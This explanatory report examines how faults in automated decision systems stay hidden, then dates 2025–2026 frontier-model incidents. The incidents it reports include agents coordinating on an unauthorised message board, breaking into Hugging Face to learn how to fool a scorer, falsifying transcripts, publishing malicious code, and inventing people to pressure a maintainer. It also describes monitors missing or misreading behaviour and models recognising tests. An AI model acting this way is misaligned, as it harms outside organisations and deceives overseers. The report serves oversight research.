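In some experiments, wrong suggestions have made people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

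Training people in how AI fails does not reliably stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, this group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's.

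*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect. Medical experts estimated from tissue images whether a percentage was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher.

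Operators can easily miss a small harmful effect because the same system may improve decisions overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, diagnostic accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, average accuracy would rise by nearly 12 points. A hospital that tracked only the average would see a clear improvement and have little reason to look at the cases that got worse.

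Checking also takes effort. In a randomized experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help, and they were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. People may also get out of practice at catching mistakes when a system seldom makes them. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters given a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect that came from the more experienced recruiters.

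There is substantial evidence against this view. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to take care over tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work.

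Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a screen showing drug doses recommended by an AI. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses if the machine were about to give them automatically. The figure is 92% including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. But the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had chosen their own dose before seeing the AI's, and they were under no time pressure.

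Judges also seem quite willing to ignore risk scores. The review *Man and machine* reports that in the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, judges followed the score's recommendations about 70% of the time, and their error rates were not significantly different with the score than without it. The review found no sign that judges rely on scores too much. However, the trial is weak evidence about judges in general because it evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out.

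### Overrides that reveal nothing

Staff can correct a wrong score without anyone learning that the system is faulty. The best evidence comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it missed parts of families' histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). When the displayed score was 11 to 15 out of 20, call workers sent almost 60% of reports for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise.

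The workers compensated for many of the errors, but the fault was discovered only some time after launch. They could see the tool's score but not the data used to calculate it. A worker who knew that a family had a long history with the agency could disagree with a low score, but could not see that the tool had counted the history as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova suggest that workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. They add that workers might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

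The county could have counted overrides and looked for patterns, but staff override correct advice too. In the intensive care study, doctors stopped 29% of the safe doses. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 recommended doses are unsafe. At the study's rates, doctors would stop 83 unsafe doses and 2,871 safe ones, so fewer than 3% of their overrides would be of unsafe doses.

Bail judges' overrides are even less informative. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated how well judges in an American city performed when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance.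 The other 10% beat it, apparently by using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. To learn about the algorithm's errors from overrides, a court would first have to identify the judges whose overrides improved on its recommendations.

### Scattered complaints

When a system wrongly flags someone, that person and the office handling their complaint usually see only the one case. Suppose a fault stops payments to 1,000 people across a country, 5% of them appeal, and the appeals are split evenly among 25 offices. Each office gets two cases, which look like ordinary mistakes. An office that upholds both appeals gets two people their money back but leaves the fault in place.

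Complaints depend on people knowing that something has happened to them. Grimon and Mills note that families often don't know that anyone reported them to child protection if the agency decides not to investigate. A family that needed help and didn't get it because of a low score would therefore often not know there was anything to complain about. In the Horizon affair, people did complain, but the Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble.

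The evidence for this mechanism comes from court cases and inquiries, which show that people struggled alone for years. They do not show how much sooner the operator would have found the fault if someone had collected the complaints in one place.

### Split responsibility

A hospital that buys a score may assume that the vendor has tested it, and the vendor may never learn what happened to the hospital's patients. After outsiders criticised its sepsis model, Epic said that hospitals should have tuned it before use. Workday's contracts leave job applicants' records with the employers, so Workday does not control the data needed to test its tools.

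Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used the 2024 hospital survey to find out who was responsible for evaluating predictive models. Of the hospitals that used such models, 80% used some from the company that supplied their electronic records. In 74%, more than one body was responsible for evaluation, and a quarter of hospitals named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with good practice in banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a bank's models. Having several groups check a model is useful if each does its own checks, but it can also lead people in each group to assume that another group has done them.

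The hospitals' answers suggest that this sometimes happens. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, but 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had evaluated the models for accuracy, 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias, and 18% did not know whether anyone monitored them once they were in use.

It is also often unclear who should maintain a model once it is in use. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of models in clinical use, found signs that many had no plan for updates. Even Wong and colleagues' test of Epic's redesigned model in four health systems used data from immediately after each site introduced it, so it can't show how the model performs several years later.

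### Incentives against looking

An agency can put a system's expected savings in its budget as soon as it approves the system, as the Australian government did with Robodebt. The damage from errors comes years later and often falls on other people. Testing the system costs money now, and a bad result puts those savings at risk.

Some organisations never checked their systems for bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. This may be because of their budgets, a shortage of statisticians or the lack of any legal duty to test.

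The evidence about the incentives of individual decision-makers is better. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that judges are less likely to be held liable for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the decision. If so, judges risk more blame by overriding the algorithm than by following it, even when they suspect that it is wrong.

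### Warnings that change nothing

In some cases, people inside the organisation knew about the problem. Before Robodebt began, government lawyers doubted that its method was legal, and Fujitsu's staff kept a log of Horizon's faults. Such warnings had little effect because the people who could stop the system either did not receive them or had already committed to it.

An organisation can also be warned about a system and not be persuaded. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates about Smart Check, its experimental fraud model. In March 2022 the council told the city to abandon the project, arguing that it threatened citizens' rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there had been "too much emotion in that group", according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes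 Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city made some changes the council had suggested, such as removing age from the model, but continued the project. Two months after the council's warning, the city's own analysts found serious bias in the model.

### When operators did find the fault

Amsterdam is also the best counterexample, because its staff tested the model before the city relied on it. Their results from May 2022, reported by the Pulitzer Center, showed that people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones, and that men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The staff ran the same kind of test on the city's caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The caseworkers' results gave the city a standard for judging the software, which operators rarely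 have.

Several circumstances made the fault easier to find and act on. The city had decided in advance that fairness meant wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. Caseworkers were still screening applications in the usual way, so when bias reappeared in the pilot, the city could drop the model without replacing it. Missing outcomes remained a problem, since the model had learned from 3,400 past investigations and the city knew much less about people it had never investigated.

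Allegheny County also differed in disclosing its fault and letting researchers study it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova write that such technical faults are not uncommon, but that it is uncommon for an organisation to be open about them. Other operators may have found and repaired similar faults without telling anyone.

### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the mechanisms by how strong the evidence is that each can keep an operator from finding a fault or acting on it. The order is a judgement and does not reflect how much damage each does.

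| Rank | Mechanism | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing outcomes | Follows logically wherever a decision prevents the outcome | The number of hidden errors is usually unknown |
| 2 | Staff who accept wrong advice, or correct it without exposing the fault | Randomized experiments and the Allegheny fault | Automation bias is weaker among experts doing their real work |
| 3 | Warnings that change nothing | Documents and testimony from official inquiries | Comes from a few scandals |
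| 4 | Self-confirming data | Mathematical proof by Ensign and colleagues | The size of the effect in real cities is uncertain |
| 5 | Split responsibility | The hospital survey analysed by Chang and colleagues | Shows how hospitals divide the work, not that this hid a fault |
| 6 | Scattered complaints | Court cases such as Horizon | No comparison with operators that pooled complaints |
| 7 | Incentives against looking | Albright's study of judges, and operators that never tested | The motives of organisations are mostly inferred |

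Incentives rank last here because motives are hard to study, but they may deserve a higher place. An operator can investigate a random sample of cases, pool complaints and show staff a score's inputs fairly cheaply, but it won't do any of these unless it wants to know about its errors.

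## How quickly has misaligned behaviour in frontier models been noticed?

A frontier model does thousands of different jobs, so its release date is a poor starting point for timing any one kind of misbehaviour. For the incidents of 2025 and 2026, it makes more sense to measure from when the behaviour began to when the developer or tester noticed it, and to when the public learned of it. The known cases went unnoticed for between a few hours and about seven months. These figures are not directly comparable with the lags of several years in older systems, which are measured from first use.

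### Released products

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users were soon posting conversations in which the model praised obviously bad ideas. On April 27 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that it had become too flattering. The company began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, it disclosed that a few expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the model anyway because automated test results were good and users in a small trial liked the new version. None of the tests it used to make that decision measured flattery, and a trial that asks people what they like is a poor way to detect it. OpenAI first explained that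 it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In the May account, it added that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X on July 8, 2025. xAI said it had changed the bot's instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, noticed the posts in the morning and switched off Grok's replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change. Musk first said the model had been too eager to please its users. On July 12 xAI blamed its new instructions, in which it had told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the posts it answered.

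Both faults were easy to notice because Grok's posts were public and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users who could compare it with the previous week's version. A small increase in flattery might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates, so a milder form of the problem may have started before April 25.

Later misbehaviour in released products is harder to date. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Government-Backed Study Finds AI Agents Ignoring Instructions* describes a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, documented nearly 700 cases of misbehaviour between October 2025 and March 2026 by AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Some agents ignored direct instructions, and some destroyed files without permission. The study found that cases increased five-fold over the period, but more use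 and more reporting could explain part of the increase.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The case with the most detailed timeline happened inside OpenAI. On May 12, 2026, during training, an agent left a note on an internal software server asking other agents for a file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board without OpenAI's authorisation. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team observed both behaviours around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report.

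On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused a second alert. This time the security team took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

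The next day agents built a new message board. Between July 11 and 13 some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and disclosed it on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but did not know which model powered it. On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data.

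OpenAI's next alert came on July 19, when agents were attacking the company's own research systems. At first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

Hugging Face learned who was behind the intrusion nine days after it began. OpenAI grasped what its agents were doing ten weeks after the first note on the server, and about eight weeks after its own staff first saw the signs. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

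### Anthropic searches its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next day. It notified the three affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

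All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented target's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises. The models attacked real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone at Anthropic or Irregular knew.

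Another incident was less than a week old when it was discovered. The model Claude Mythos 5 had published a software package containing malicious code on PyPI, the main public source of add-ons for the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. According to Anthropic, PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour.

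Anthropic did not name the package, but an outsider known as Boyd identified it with help from AI. In *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, Hakan (2026) checked the identification against PyPI's public records. According to those records, the package was uploaded on July 18 and PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. The records also show 19 downloads that day, which is compatible with Anthropic's 15 systems because one machine can download a package twice. Few of the incidents left public records that could be checked this way.

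The July search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six (about one in 23,500) were involved in the three incidents. But Anthropic disclosed on September 9 that this search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that it included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and might have stayed hidden if Anthropic had not been preparing material for an outside investigator.

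Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic doesn't have many similar break-ins still unnoticed, but four known cases are too few to show what share of incidents the search would catch. If the search had only a 70% chance of catching each incident, it would still catch all four about a quarter of the time ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$). Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, which makes finding them again a weaker test. Because the first scan selected transcripts by signs of internet access, the search could overlook misbehaviour that stayed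 inside the test environment.

### The British test, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed its incident much sooner. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28, 2026. On the morning of July 28, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI published its account on August 4, after notifying GitHub, the software platform where the worst of the activity took place.

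In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Someone challenged the code in public while the agent was still running. Outsiders therefore probably recognised an attack before AISI did, though they had no reason to know it came from a government test.

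AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Their unauthorised actions began four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It has since reviewed older tests, scanning about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

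Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's July search. The searches covered different models and exercises, so the rates do not measure the same thing. AISI's agents also had a working connection from the start, and in some runs a faulty prompt gave them the impression that they could not solve the task within the rules.

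Meta disclosed that one of its models had gained internet access through a testing error and then exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Google also confirmed a case, which The Indian Express reported in September 2026 under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

### The dates side by side

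| Incident | Began | Developer or tester noticed | What prompted them | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 24–25, 2025 | By April 27 | Users' complaints | Within days, from users |
| Grok's extremist posts | July 7–8, 2025 | July 8 | Posts on X | The same day, from the posts |
| OpenAI's agents | May 2026; Hugging Face breach from July 11 | July 19–20 | A security alert | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
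| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Gathering transcripts for METR | September 9 |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April 2026 | July 24 | OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 package | July 18, 2026 | July 24 | OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 |
| UK AISI's test | July 25, 2026 | July 28 | A security alert | August 4 |

For OpenAI, the third column gives the date the company understood what was happening, although individual employees had seen parts of it in May and June.

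Seven cases are too few for a meaningful average. Five happened during tests, and the developer or tester discovered none of these through monitoring built to watch the test. AISI and OpenAI found out through general security tools, and Anthropic through searches prompted by someone else. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents involved different technical failures but shared a lack of monitoring.

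Apart from Hugging Face's announcement and the complaints about GPT-4o and Grok, the public knows about these cases because the organisations responsible chose to disclose them. A developer that has never searched its transcripts has nothing to disclose, so Anthropic's longer list may only mean that it looked harder. Other cases exist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results. As with older systems, the table is biased because it leaves out any incident that has stayed hidden for longer than seven months.

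In the test cases, the testers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that released products have, so these incidents can't show how often a model would behave this way for an ordinary customer. They are better evidence about detection. Nobody outside was using these models, so there were no outside users to expose the behaviour, as thousands did with GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend.

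### How the explanations changed

Anthropic revised its first explanation after about a month. On July 30 it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic still blamed the faulty set-up but also identified two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On September 9 it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

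The company changed its mind because of experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

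In July Anthropic said that the newest of its three models had stopped attacking once it identified its target as real, and cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. Researchers later used the same method to rerun that model from points in its transcript. It kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the stop in the original run may have been luck.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise from the British incident as a simulation and reached a similar view of it. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Because the targets really were simulated, it is hard to know how far the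 findings apply to live systems. The paper still recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

OpenAI first said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers to ExploitGym. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the transcripts and found a different main motive. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents believed that the test's automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

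OpenAI's August post still describes looking up solutions online as a main motive for the attack, but acknowledges that many agents kept attacking days after they had the right answer. It adds that the scorer OpenAI used did not make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack gained them nothing. The motive matters for detection because agents that want to fool a scorer have a reason to falsify their transcripts, while the transcripts of agents that only want answers remain a reliable record of what they did.

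### What the developers' own checks missed

Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. But it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added such an exercise to its tests.

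OpenAI and Anthropic both had automatic monitors, but mostly did not use them on the tests where the misaligned behaviour occurred. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and its coverage was weakest for tests run by contractors.

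OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitors with hindsight to catch this kind of behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly they would catch something new. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff let the test continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

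When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old incidents, those that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. Those that read the chain of thought after a run caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, a mistake Anthropic's staff had also made in July.

Developers catch some misbehaviour early. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that a model called Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, which suggested it was learning to game its training. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. But according to the same account, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use for longer.

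The tests have proved easier to fix than the models. Anthropic and AISI had stopped the tests involved before the incidents became public. But in Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still misbehaved about 30% of the time. By that measure, the behaviour had not been fully corrected by September.

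### Outside investigations

METR signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR appears to have published no findings from the investigation by early December 2026. In October it published a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the Risk Report and involved no investigation of the incidents. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing from it.

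Wijk and colleagues have finished their investigation at OpenAI. They spent six days at the company's offices, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and these agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

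They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small passages, so that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. Whenever the agents wrote about their reasons, they said they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and did not mention people. But investigators and monitors rely on the same records, so an agent that learned to falsify more of them could mislead both.

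OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The incidents in May and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope, so the only detailed account of why the early warnings led to so little comes from OpenAI. Legal action could change that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the breach and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

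## How far does the older record apply to frontier models?

The frontier incidents that anyone has dated went unnoticed for seven months at most, while the median for the older systems was about four years. That may mean that failures in frontier models come to light faster, or that the slow ones are still hidden. The incidents can't settle this, because nobody could yet have observed a four-year lag in a model released last year. The older record can help by analogy, in an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

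1. Older systems failed unnoticed for years for five reasons:
   - a. Vendors and operators did most of the testing themselves.
   - b. The people affected often didn't know that a system was involved.
   - c. The operator's records lacked the outcomes that would have revealed errors.
   - d. People who saw signs of a fault didn't connect them, or had reasons not to pursue them.
   - e. A proper search usually began only after an outside event.
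2. Organisations use frontier models under many of the same conditions.
3. Failures in frontier models will therefore probably go unnoticed for similar periods.

Frontier models' resemblance to older systems doesn't by itself show that their failures will also be found late, because they may have other features that expose failures quickly. The four-year median delay also comes from a few well-known cases, so the causes of delay are a better guide than the median.

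### What frontier models share with older systems

Developers still do most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, though outside testers also examined the models.

A developer's in-house evidence can be weak. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could in their final answers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, which METR thought might have pressured them. Few vendors of older systems let critics examine their evidence this closely, although Anthropic kept the right to veto the review.

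People who use a chatbot know they are talking to one, but others affected by a model may not know that one is involved. When an AI agent enters a company's server, the company has no obvious way to tell the agent from a human attacker. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them.

Developers lack data on outcomes too. If a user asks for medical advice and never returns, the developer has a complete record of the advice but doesn't know whether the user got better. The incidents also support the last two reasons. OpenAI's staff saw early signs and did not connect them, and Anthropic did not search its transcripts until after OpenAI's disclosure.

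### What could shorten the lag

The biggest difference with frontier models is that developers can search their transcripts long after the event. They can also rerun a model from any point in a transcript, whereas a court can't go back and see what a defendant it detained would have done if released.

This advantage depends on how much the developer records and reads. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all. By August, automatic monitors read about half the output of Anthropic's internal agents, and people reviewed about 50 runs a week, according to the blog rud.is (2026). In September, Anthropic wrote that monitoring after the fact covered nearly all internal use of agents. These figures measure slightly different things, but coverage has clearly grown.

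A search also finds only what the monitor recognises as misbehaviour. When Anthropic ran a monitor on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published malicious code, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the model's written reasoning included and about 50% without it. Removing the reasoning would not always help, though. The same monitor caught another of the incidents only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm its actions were doing.

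Developers also have far more users than any older vendor had. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT at more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. With that many users, some quickly notice a fault that appears in most conversations, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Users are much less reliable at revealing rare or private harms. For example, few harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm reached the AI Incident Database as individual reports.

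Developers replace models within months, whereas Horizon ran for decades. But replacing a model ends a fault only if the next model doesn't have it. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic tested its models back to the Claude 4 series of 2025 for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing a task. It had described aspects of the problem before but had not measured it closely. Most of the older models scored worse than Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, while the newest models scored much better. The fault had therefore persisted through several generations of models.

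### No single task to validate

A general-purpose model has no single outcome to validate it against, because people use it for so many things. OpenAI found that, six months after signing up, ChatGPT users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. A test of how well a model writes contracts is poor evidence of how well it comforts a grieving user or repairs a database.

Testers therefore have to guess which situations matter. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent how a model will behave in actual use is an open research problem. Its tests missed the combination of circumstances behind the 2026 incidents.

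The problem is smaller for an operator that uses the model for only one task. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge notes can check a sample of summaries against the notes, whatever else the model can do. It would need to repeat the check when the developer replaces the model.

### Models that recognise tests

A frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a sepsis score does the same calculation whether a researcher or a nurse will read the result.

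*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts, but it used different material.

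These studies measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. How often they do so unprompted varies widely. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks extremely rare.

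Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, since it may do so without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for unmentioned recognition in Mythos 5.1 by translating the model's internal activity into words. In some transcripts, the translation indicated that the model took the situation for a test, though it never said so. In some of these cases it behaved well, and in others it complied with a request it apparently expected the testers to want it to refuse.

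The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is also mixed. When Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention a test, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found effects that differed in size and direction between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

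If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves. The test can also overestimate this, because a model that treats its environment as simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Testers who don't know which effect is larger can't correct the estimate.

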